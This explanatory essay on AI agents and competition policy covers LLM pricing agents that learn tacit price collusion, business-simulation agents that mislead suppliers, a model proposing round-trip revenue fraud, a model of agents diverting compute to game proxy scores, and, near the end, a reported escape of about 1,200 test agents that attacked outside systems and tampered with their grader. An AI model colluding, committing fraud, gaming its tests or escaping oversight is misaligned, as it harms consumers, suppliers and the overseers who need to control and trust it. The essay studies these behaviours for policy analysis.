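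Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to maximise the user's long-run profit. One added only that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options, and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the more cautious wording, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. Models given the cautious wording answered correctly when asked about the effect of lower prices, so the reminder didn't supply missing knowledge. A shop owner could easily write either version without intending to fix prices.

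A possible reason is that models with the cautious wording wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in each run, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, so they don't come from a weakness of GPT-4.

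### Different sellers and real markets

Both experiments mostly used identical programs. Real competitors may have different software, data and goals, which could make coordination harder. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They made some sellers "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a longer period.

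| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

A language model paired with a Q-learning program also failed to keep prices high for long. A gap in ability between models made little difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one. But Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived when sellers used different pricing programs, so a variety of programs does not reliably protect against high prices.

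The way a company sets up its agent also affects prices, and an inspector who read only the agent's instructions would miss this. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. In 25 of 28 pairings of standard learning programs, prices eventually fell to about the competitive level. But language models could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. When the models saw only a summary of their own profits and set a range of prices every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level.

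Some evidence comes from real markets, though none of it is about language models. Keppo and colleagues report that Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised German petrol stations' margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software had only helped each station judge demand, it should have raised a station's margins whatever its neighbours used. But the researchers had to infer which stations had the software from sudden changes in how those stations set prices. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which markups grew faster at American firms that adopted AI pricing. That is weaker evidence of collusion, because a firm can raise its markup by learning what its own customers will pay.

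### Agents that run whole businesses

In newer tests, AI agents do more than set prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, usually four agents each start with $500 and run a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They can see one another's prices and exchange messages. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) confirms that their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. Other researchers have reported that agents in similar business simulations colluded on prices and misled suppliers.

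*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulated a supply chain of two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers over 90 days. Eight models took turns running one roaster, while agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Sonnet 5.5 also did best as the roaster, with an average profit of $15,925 and a gross margin of 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra made $14,369 with a margin of 40 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210 with a margin of 8 per cent. The roaster's competitor and starting resources were the same every time, so the differences came from how well each model ran the business and bargained. Sonnet 5.5 charged more for its coffee and paid far less for its beans. A skilled agent can therefore get much more out of the same market position, and the effect on its supplier may be much like that of monopsony. However, each model had only three runs.

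Sugiura and colleagues also gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra then proposed that the two sell goods back and forth at inflated prices, so that each could report more revenue without doing more business. Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, but other models often accepted. This is accounting fraud rather than price collusion, but both need a willing partner, so testing one agent alone would not reveal whether another agent would go along.

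### A preference for AI-written text

AI agents can also affect competition as buyers. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. When GPT-4 had written the AI text, the results were as follows.

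| Items | Language models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If AI text were simply better, people should have preferred it about as strongly as the models did. But Laurito and colleagues had only 13 human judges, who were research assistants, not shoppers. With text from the older GPT-3.5, the difference disappeared for films. Some models also tended to choose whichever item came first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

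Suppose two sellers offer the same product to 100 AI shopping agents and earn $5 a sale. If both write their own descriptions, each makes 50 sales. If one pays for an AI-written description and wins 89 sales, it earns $195 more before the fee. The other then has the same reason to pay, and once both do, each is back to 50 sales but has paid the fee. Laurito and colleagues call this fee a "gate tax". It is tiny when a description costs a few cents, but it could become serious if agents came to prefer text from the most expensive models.

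Language models' preference for model-written text resembles a platform's self-preferencing, because an intermediary favours one group of sellers for reasons unrelated to the product. The motive is different, since Amazon earns money when its search results favour its own brands, while a language model earns nothing from its choice and its developer may not know about the preference. The models in the experiment also favoured text from other companies' models, so the benefit doesn't go to one firm. The resemblance would be much closer if a developer's shopping agent favoured descriptions written with that developer's own tools.

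Other companies can deliberately exploit such a preference. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited shopping agents' biases. This left consumers worse off, even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement with each other.

### Pinter's model of an AI that diverts resources

A misaligned agent could also use its owner's resources for something else. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices would restrain it. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the model, a software firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to raising a proxy score, for example by passing tests without writing software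 that does the job. It maximises

m × profit(a) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

where m is the share of income that firms expect to keep, ψ is how much weight the agent gives to the proxy score, and b₀ sets how quickly the reward for further diversion falls.

Suppose AI agents everywhere start diverting more capacity away from useful work. Engineers then have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer of them at the old wage, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since the agents value profit as well as their scores, they then have a reason to move some capacity back to useful work. This limits the diversion through lower pay for people, and it would fail if the agents cared only about their scores.

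Shared risk has the opposite effect. In the model, diversion raises the chance of an event that destroys much of the economy's output, such as a disruption that spreads through systems many firms use. The loss reduces profits but not the proxy score, so when agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, useful work looks less worthwhile and they divert more themselves.

In one of Pinter's examples, the economy can settle with agents diverting 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity, although small disturbances would push it away from 35 per cent. At 3 per cent, the chance of the event is about 14 per cent and firms expect to keep 86 per cent of their income. At 87 per cent, the risk outweighs the restraint from prices. Useful AI is so scarce that another unit of it adds five times as much output, but the event is almost certain and would destroy 99 per cent of output, so firms expect to keep only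 about 2 per cent of their income.

Pinter chose these numbers to show that several outcomes are possible. When Pinter asked four language models for more plausible values, their central answers implied a single outcome, in which agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity. Those answers are informed guesses, since nobody has measured how much AI agents divert across an economy.

### One controller for many firms

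So far each agent has been too small to affect wages. Pinter then lets one controller direct the AI in a fraction α of all firms, as a company that supplied agents to many businesses might. The controller acts as if the return on useful work were multiplied by

1 − ℓ × α + α × (1 − ℓ) × e × a / γ

Here ℓ is the share of output that goes to wages, γ is the percentage by which output rises with 1 per cent more useful AI, and e measures how fast growing diversion reduces the share of income that firms expect to keep. The controller diverts more than separate agents would if the result is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

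The term with the minus sign represents the effect on wages. Useful AI makes workers more productive, so firms compete for them and pay rises at every firm the controller serves. A large controller takes into account that diverting capacity reduces the wages its firms pay as well as their output, which makes diversion cheaper. Similarly, the mine in Robinson's monopsony model hires fewer people because each new worker raises everyone's pay. In Pinter's model, though, the owners still compete for workers, and the controller affects pay only through how much useful AI it supplies.

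The last term concerns the risk that an agent's diversion creates for other firms. A small agent ignores this risk, but a controller with many clients bears more of it, because a harmful event would reduce all its clients' profits.

Suppose one controller runs the AI in every firm, ℓ is 0.4, γ is 0.2 and a is about 1. If diverting another hundredth of capacity reduces the share of income that firms expect to keep by 0.05 per cent, e is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1 − 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.75, so diversion rises. If the reduction is 0.2 per cent, e is 0.2 and the multiplier is 1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, so diversion falls. Concentration is therefore most harmful in this model when misbehaviour is wasteful but not very dangerous. These results assume that the controller cares about its clients' combined profits, and there is no evidence yet that any AI supplier's agents do.

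### Can competition between AI providers improve alignment?

Pinter's firms can't switch to a better-behaved AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a choice of AIs can protect users even if all of them are misaligned. Its main example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug X is worth 6 to a patient and drug Y is worth 8, and each company's AI adds 4 to the value of its own drug.

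| Treatment | Value to the patient | Company X's AI | Company Y's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Drug Y | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Collina and colleagues' condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own goals, apart from a constant. Suppose Company X's AI favours the worse of two drugs and another AI has the opposite bias. If the two biases cancel out, the average ranks the drugs as the patient would. The condition gets easier to meet as more AIs with different biases become available.

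They prove that if the condition holds, and a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user which action is best, the user does as well in any equilibrium between the misaligned AIs as with the aligned one. If one AI hides a fact to help its sponsor, another AI whose sponsor gains from revealing the fact can do so. The user can also do nearly as well by testing all the AIs and then relying on the best one, because each provider must compete to be chosen. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users who want different things.

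Collina and colleagues tested the condition by giving up to 100 versions of a language model slightly different instructions and having them rate films and judge ethical dilemmas. The best weighted average matched the target ratings much better than any single version. The same was true of people's answers to opinion surveys. This is good evidence that a suitable average often exists, but it doesn't show that companies selling AI would compete as the theory assumes.

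Competition also doesn't remove a bias that all the AIs share. Suppose exercise would be worth 9 to the patient and no company sells it. Both AIs value exercise at 9, but their average for drug Y is 10, so drug Y still ranks first even though exercise is better. The preference for AI-written text may be a bias of this kind, since models from several developers had it. The theory also assumes that each provider acts for itself. If the drug companies' AIs learned not to criticise each other's products, as pricing programs learn not to undercut each other, the doctor could consult all of them and still not hear about a drug's faults.

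## What competition law can do, and how well it has worked

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) targets particular acts and leaves alone a good deal of market power that firms gained in other ways. Executives at the two drug companies would risk prosecution if they agreed not to criticise each other's products, but probably nobody would have broken the law if the companies' AIs learned to avoid such criticism without communicating.

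### What the law forbids

Section 2 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market. Courts require proof that a firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct rather than a better product, business skill or luck. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* gives one version of the test for exclusionary conduct. The conduct must be capable of creating or prolonging monopoly power by damaging rivals' opportunities. It must also bring consumers no benefit, be unnecessary for the benefit the firm claims, or do harm out of proportion to that benefit.

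Suppose an AI developer has 80 per cent of a market because its model is the best. American law allows it to hold that share and to charge as much as customers will pay. If it pays phone makers to refuse rival assistants, it probably breaks the law. If it builds its own assistant into a phone that it makes, whether that is legal depends on how much customers gain and how much rivals lose. In a 1945 case against Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand gave the usual reason for tolerating monopoly when he wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". Firms would have less reason to compete if they expected to be punished for winning.

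Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance itself is lawful in the EU too, but EU courts hold that it brings a special responsibility not to damage the competition that remains. Article 102 also covers unfair prices, though the European Commission rarely brings such cases. Unlike the US Department of Justice, which has to persuade a judge first, the Commission can decide a case itself and fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The firm can then appeal.

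Merger control lets authorities act before anyone has done anything wrong. American law prohibits a merger that may substantially lessen competition, and the EU's test is similar. Acting early avoids having to undo harm later, but it requires authorities to predict a merger's effects. Regulators did not oppose Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued over both in 2020, according to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*.

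### Shared pricing software

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between firms, and two American appeals courts have considered whether hotels can make such an agreement by using the same pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against casino hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged more than the Las Vegas plaintiffs. They said each hotel gave the software its current, private prices and occupancy, knew its competitors did the same, and mostly followed the recommendations. The court decided only that the case could continue, so collusion has not been proved.

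Mayer Brown concludes that both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. The Justice Department has made the same distinction in its settlements over RealPage, a program that recommends rents to landlords. A settlement it proposed in September would bar the property manager Pinnacle from using pricing software that draws on other landlords' sensitive data.

This line gives companies a clear rule, but the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would be on the lawful side of it, because they learned to collude without sharing private data. The European Commission doesn't need to prove a formal agreement, because an exchange of information can be enough, but even in Europe a firm may lawfully respond to prices it observes for itself. Tacit collusion between AI agents is therefore the largest gap in the law on pricing.

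### Break-ups

The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906, more than 30 years after the company began getting secret discounts from railways. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. By then its share of American oil refining had fallen from about 90 per cent to around 65, partly because new oil fields in Texas had brought in rivals. The same shareholders owned all the successor companies at first, and most of them kept to their old territories for years, so competition among them developed slowly.

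AT&T is a better argument for break-ups. It owned most of America's local telephone networks and also sold long-distance calls, so it could disadvantage long-distance rivals, which needed those networks to reach customers. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T settled in 1982. At the start of 1984 it gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. Those companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. By the mid-1990s AT&T's share of long-distance revenue had dropped from about 90 per cent to a little over half. Prices had also fallen a long way, partly because regulators had cut connection charges. By the end of 2006, mergers had reunited four of the seven regional companies under the AT&T name.

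### Orders about conduct

The US government sued Microsoft in May 1998, and Judge Jackson ordered a break-up in June 2000. A year later the appeals court upheld the finding of unlawful exclusion but overturned the break-up order, partly because the judge had not held a hearing on it. A settlement that took effect in 2002 barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to disclose technical information that rivals needed. Microsoft was so slow to produce usable documents that the court extended parts of the settlement until 2011.

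The antitrust order against Microsoft came too late to help Netscape. It may have helped Google, which grew in those years without Microsoft blocking its search engine on Windows, but nobody can show what Microsoft would have done without the order.

A firm can also obey an order in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2021 a judge told Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged up to 27 per cent on purchases made through them, which left developers little reason to use them. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025. On 11 January 2027 the Supreme Court will consider whether a company can be in contempt for breaking the "spirit" of an order whose text didn't ban the company's conduct, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. If Apple wins, judges will have to foresee each evasion and prohibit it explicitly. People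 who write contracts or reward functions for AI have the same difficulty.

### Google search

The Justice Department sued Google over its default contracts in October 2020 and won in August 2024. The government then asked for the sale of Google's Chrome browser and, if other measures failed, its Android operating system. Judge Mehta rejected both requests in September 2025 (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

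Google may no longer make exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini app. It may still pay to be the default if the deal lasts no more than a year and the partner can also offer rivals' products. Google also has to give qualified competitors some of its index of web pages and some data on what users click. These competitors can license Google's search results for five years while they build their own technology, but in the first year they may use those results for no more than 40 per cent of searches.

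The judge refused to ban payments altogether because phone makers and small browser companies depend on them. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome, applying a test from the Microsoft case. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that a break-up requires a "significant causal connection" between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly. Google had also kept its monopoly by lawful means, such as the quality of its search results. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks the refusal to order a sale was correct.

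The test protects firms from losing what they earned fairly. But it is hardest to meet when exclusion has worked best, because there are no strong rivals to show how the market might have developed. Consumers who sued Google over the same contracts lost for a similar reason. The judge in their case found no evidence that they would have had a better search engine without Google's conduct.

Judge Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and in May 2026 he refused to suspend parts of it during the appeals. The restrictions on contracts were relatively simple, but the data sharing was complicated. At a hearing on 30 October he expressed concern that the preparations were still taking so long (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November the committee of experts overseeing the work reported that AI companies could receive Google's results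 too (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

Google is appealing the finding that it broke the law. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case also want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default. They argue that Google is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The court will hear the case in January.

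### Google's advertising technology

Many websites sell their advertising space through two Google products, a server that chooses which advertisement to show and an exchange that auctions the space. The Justice Department sued Google in January 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied the two products and monopolised both markets. The government asked her to order Google to sell the exchange, but she refused on 2 September 2026.

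The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains why Judge Brinkema did not order Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX. The government had not found a buyer, and the exchange depends on systems with more than 100 million lines of code. Other companies have taken five to eight years to move software on that scale, while Google could implement new rules on its conduct within 15 months. Brinkema also applied the causation test from the Microsoft case and rejected what she called "an unrealistic desire for certainty" that Google would behave.

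Google will have to let websites use either product without the other and give rival advertising servers bids on the same terms as its own. It must also let websites set different minimum prices on different exchanges. The government's expert estimated that this change alone would cut the exchange's fee from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent. On that estimate, a website would keep an extra $3.40 of every $100 that advertisers spend, so rules on conduct can be worth a lot even when ownership stays the same.

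The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief". Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, is much less satisfied, because Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another and the judge struck out nearly all the provisions against retaliation. The order will also last six years instead of the 15 the government requested, and setting up enforcement will use some of that time. The European Commission has said that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

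No order is in force yet. The two sides have sent Judge Brinkema competing drafts, which AdExchanger compares in *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*. The government would give Google six months to connect its exchange to an independent auction tool, and Google wants twelve. Google also wants up to two more years to apply the changes outside the United States. An order would take effect 60 days after the judge signs it, and Google plans to appeal.

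### Meta

The FTC lost its case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, in November 2025. It had asked the court to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but the judge found that Meta had no monopoly in social networking. The FTC argues on appeal that he should have considered the market as it was when the agency sued in 2020 (Koenig 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replies that it has no monopoly now because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. The appeals court will hear this case in January too (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

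Looking at the present makes sense because breaking up a firm does little for a market that has already become competitive. But the rule also rewards delay. A firm that bought a future rival could keep it if the case took long enough for another competitor to appear, and it would also keep the profits it made in the meantime.

### Rules set in advance

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm in each case. It designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers", based mainly on their turnover and number of users, and all of them must follow the same rules. For example, they may not unfairly rank their own products above others', and they have to let rival services work with their operating systems. The rules have applied to the first gatekeepers, including Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, since March 2024. The list of services covered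 includes virtual assistants, but legislators wrote it before ChatGPT came out.

Britain's version, which started in January 2025, is more selective. The Competition and Markets Authority must find that a firm has "strategic market status" in a particular activity before it can write rules for that firm. In October 2025, it designated Google in search, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. Rules written this way can fit each firm better, but they take longer to make and give firms more decisions to lobby over.

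The Digital Markets Act has led to penalties quickly. In April 2025, 13 months after the rules began to apply, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. The law's record on making products work together is much worse. The Commission published its first review of the law in spring 2026, and Mayer Brown reports that none of the 56 formal interoperability requests concerning one mobile platform had led to a working technical solution. Some of those requests may have been impractical or recent, but a firm that controls the technical details can evidently delay for a long time without openly refusing.

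Simpler rules have done better. When Apple had to show European iPhone users a choice of browsers, the small browser company Aloha reported a 250 per cent rise in its EU users in a month. Aloha had few users to begin with, so the rise suggests that people will try alternatives, but not that Apple lost much of the market. But Judge Mehta refused to order choice screens for search engines because he had seen no proof that they increased competition.

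### How long it takes

| Case | Conduct began | Remedy | Time from conduct to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Netscape | 1995 | Conduct order, 2002 | 7 years |
| Google search | Before 2014 | Judgment, December 2025 | More than 11 years |
| Google advertising technology | Before 2015 | None in force | More than 11 years so far |
| Facebook's purchase of Instagram | 2012 | None, appeal pending | 14 years so far |
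| Google's AdSense contracts in the EU | 2006 | Fine, 2019 | 13 years |

The AdSense case, about contracts that limited rivals' advertisements on other companies' websites, is still in court. A lower EU court cancelled the €1.49 billion fine in 2024. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended overturning that decision and sending the case back, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. The contracts ended in 2016, so an investigation can change a firm's behaviour before any judgment. The table also leaves out firms that feared a case and so never tried to exclude rivals.

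AI changes much faster than competition cases proceed. ChatGPT came out two years after the government sued Google over search. At the trial in late 2023, no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but at the hearing on remedies in April 2025, the first witness put it at the centre of the case. The case took just over five years from complaint to judgment. If a leading AI model keeps its place for about four months, the leader could change 15 times in that period. A court could easily spend years restoring competition among products that people have stopped using.

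That objection is weaker in cases about chips and cloud computing, where the same companies have led for years. Enforcers can also benefit from acting quickly. An early order to stop an exclusive contract while the case continues would need less evidence than a final judgment and would be easy to reverse.

### Which mistakes cost more

The best-known version of the Chicago school's case for restraint is *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) by Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor and later a judge. He argued that courts should usually avoid intervening when unsure, because new competitors can end a monopoly, while a mistaken ruling binds every firm until another court overturns it.

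A simple comparison of expected costs shows what this depends on. Let p be the chance that a practice is harmful. If it is, it costs the public H a year for T years. If it isn't, banning it costs B a year for N years. Prohibiting it is then worthwhile if

p × H × T > (1 − p) × B × N

Suppose a business practice is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, with a harm (H) of $100 million a year or a benefit (B) of $20 million a year. If new competitors end the harm after two years and a mistaken ban lasts 20, the expected loss is $100 million from allowing the practice and $200 million from banning it, so the court should do nothing. If dominance lasts 15 years, the expected loss from allowing the practice rises to $750 million, and the court should ban it.

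Easterbrook's argument therefore holds only if T is short. The economist Jonathan Baker replied in 2015 that people who rely on it tend to assume that markets correct themselves without showing that they do. Judge Mehta wrote in 2025 that no existing rival had taken search share from Google and no new one had entered the market. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that fines and years-long cases don't restore competition, and that it is far easier to keep a market open than to reopen it. They take the rise of nearly $200 billion in Meta's value the day after a hostile Senate hearing in 2024 as a sign that investors saw no threat to its dominance, but this is weak evidence because Meta had also just announced excellent profits and its first dividend.

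Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* describes the best recent example for Easterbrook's side, in which generative AI challenged Google's main business while the court was still deciding on a remedy. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues, however, that no AI rival has a customer base close to Google's, and that Google is adding AI to every product it owns. Even if AI eventually ends Google's lead in search, advertisers will have paid monopoly prices for more than ten years by then.

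The evidence from large platforms is strong enough to reject a general presumption against intervention. Easterbrook's point is still a good argument against break-ups, which are expensive and hard to reverse. It is much weaker against a one-year limit on default deals, which a court could lift if it proved harmful.

### Proposals for AI

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that lawsuits over individual acts will be too slow and narrow for AI, and that governments should set rules in advance. It answers the objection that AI changes too quickly for such rules by pointing out that the basic layers of the industry, from chips to applications, are fairly stable. This is convincing for chips and cloud computing but less so for models, where the leaders change every few months.

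One proposal is to separate the layers, so that a cloud company couldn't own a model developer, or a model developer couldn't sell applications that compete with its customers'. A company that doesn't own a competing product has no reason to favour it, so separation would prevent self-preferencing and most tying without anyone having to detect them. The AT&T break-up took this approach. The Congressional Research Service, discussing an earlier bill to separate large platforms, notes that such rules are easier to administer but more likely to prohibit something harmless or useful. Integration can help competition, as it did when Google developed chips partly for its own models, which are now one of the few alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Separation also wouldn't reduce a firm's power within its own layer, so Nvidia could keep its share of the chip market.

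Requiring equal access to computing would address exclusion more narrowly, but American law seldom makes a firm supply its rivals. Slawson describes a three-part test for when a refusal is illegal. The firm must have dealt with the rival before, must still sell the same product to others, and must have given up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to exclude the rival. Microsoft would probably lose in court if it had spare computing capacity and cut off every AI developer except OpenAI. If it moved that capacity to its own models instead, it could claim a business reason and would probably win, even if the models improved only slightly.

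Slawson therefore proposes "compute neutrality", under which companies would have to run their computing divisions to maximise those divisions' own profits, whoever the customers were. Developers would also have to disclose training results, which could reveal whether a company was wasting computing power to keep it from rivals. Neutrality would limit exclusion, but a neutral supplier still sells to the highest bidder, so a rich developer could outbid all the small ones when chips are scarce.

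Public-utility rules would also regulate prices. They could reduce the harm to displaced workers in Athey and Scott Morton's model. But a regulator needs to know what a service costs and how good it is, and models get cheaper so quickly that last year's price cap would usually be too high to lower prices. Such rules make more sense for cloud computing, if competition there stays weak. Public-utility rules would not prevent steering, because a chatbot with a regulated price could still persuade people to buy sponsored books.

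Governments could also build their own computing centres, which would give universities and small companies another supplier and limit what private suppliers could charge them. A centre that spent $1 billion a year would invest only 0.25 per cent of what the five largest American technology companies invested in 2025. That could pay for a lot of research and independent testing of models, but it wouldn't create a public competitor at the frontier, and much of the money would go to Nvidia. Slawson would nationalise computing only if everything else failed.

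Interoperability rules for AI agents would address lock-in by letting users move their agent's memory and permissions to a new supplier, and by requiring shops and phones to admit any agent that met the same security standards. This looks like the most useful of the proposals for consumers, and it would be easiest to adopt now, before people have years of history with one agent. The 56 requests under the Digital Markets Act show that a platform can always find another security problem to fix first. Some of those problems will be real, since an agent may have access to a person's email and bank account. Regulators would need deadlines, published technical standards and engineers of their own. Even then, the rules wouldn't affect concentration in chips or the pay of people whose work trains the models.

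None of these proposals limits political power directly. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that blocking a merger also prevents some lobbying, but separate companies can still lobby together through a trade association. Utility rules and public computing could make the problem worse, because companies would have a strong incentive to influence the officials who set prices or allocate scarce chips.

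Enforcement depends on politics too, since the president nominates the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Having several enforcers helps, because a company would find it harder to capture all of them than one. When the department chose not to challenge Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, 12 states did, and they won commitments on film production and editorial independence, though not the sale of any business. California will have its own law against monopolisation from next year, according to The Legal 500. But limiting what companies spend on elections, or how soon officials can go to work for firms they regulated, would require other kinds of law.

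## When AI developers ask to coordinate for safety

Competition law generally assumes that rivalry between firms is good for everyone else. In frontier AI, rivalry makes it harder for one developer to gain lasting control, but it can also give an advantage to whoever spends the least time on testing. An agreement to slow down could reduce the danger, but a cartel, a group of competitors who agree not to compete, would want the same agreement.

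### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers share $100 billion of profit, and each can either work carefully or race. A developer that races alone takes $80 billion and leaves its rival $20 billion. Racing costs $10 billion in extra research. Each developer that races also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each of them $100 billion. If both race, each can expect, in billions,

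50 − 10 − (0.2 × 100) = 20

Customers get better products sooner when developers race. Suppose this is worth $30 billion to customers for each developer that races. But an accident would also harm the public, and nobody knows how badly, so the table gives two cases for the size of that harm.

| $ billion | Racing developer | Careful developer | Public, if an accident costs it 100 | Public, if an accident costs it 1,000 |
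|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | – | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| One races | 60 | 10 | 20 | −70 |
| Both race | 20 | – | 40 | −140 |

In a hypothetical market with two AI developers, each earns $10 billion more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does. Both race and earn $20 billion each, although each would earn $50 billion if both slowed down. They would therefore sign an agreement to slow down if they could enforce it. The public benefits from that agreement only if an accident would cost it more than $300 billion. If an accident would cost the public $100 billion, the agreement raises the developers' combined profits by $60 billion but takes $40 billion of benefits from the public.

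Even if there were no danger, two careful developers would still earn 50 each, and two racing ones would earn 40 each, because racing costs money. A developer that raced alone would earn 70. Both would still want an agreement, and each would still be tempted to break it, so the agreement would be an ordinary cartel. Developers' desire to slow down together is therefore no evidence that doing so would help anyone else. That depends on how likely and how harmful an accident is, and the developers have most of the information about both.

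### The waiver request

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The following month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems, and the agents also tried to tamper with the program grading them. OpenAI paused some of its training, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

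Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Most accounts, including Holland & Knight's, date it to 12 September, although a Reuters report in The Indian Express puts it a day earlier. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now that models can teach researchers more about these problems, he expected even an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

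Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. The second step raised the antitrust problem, and Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

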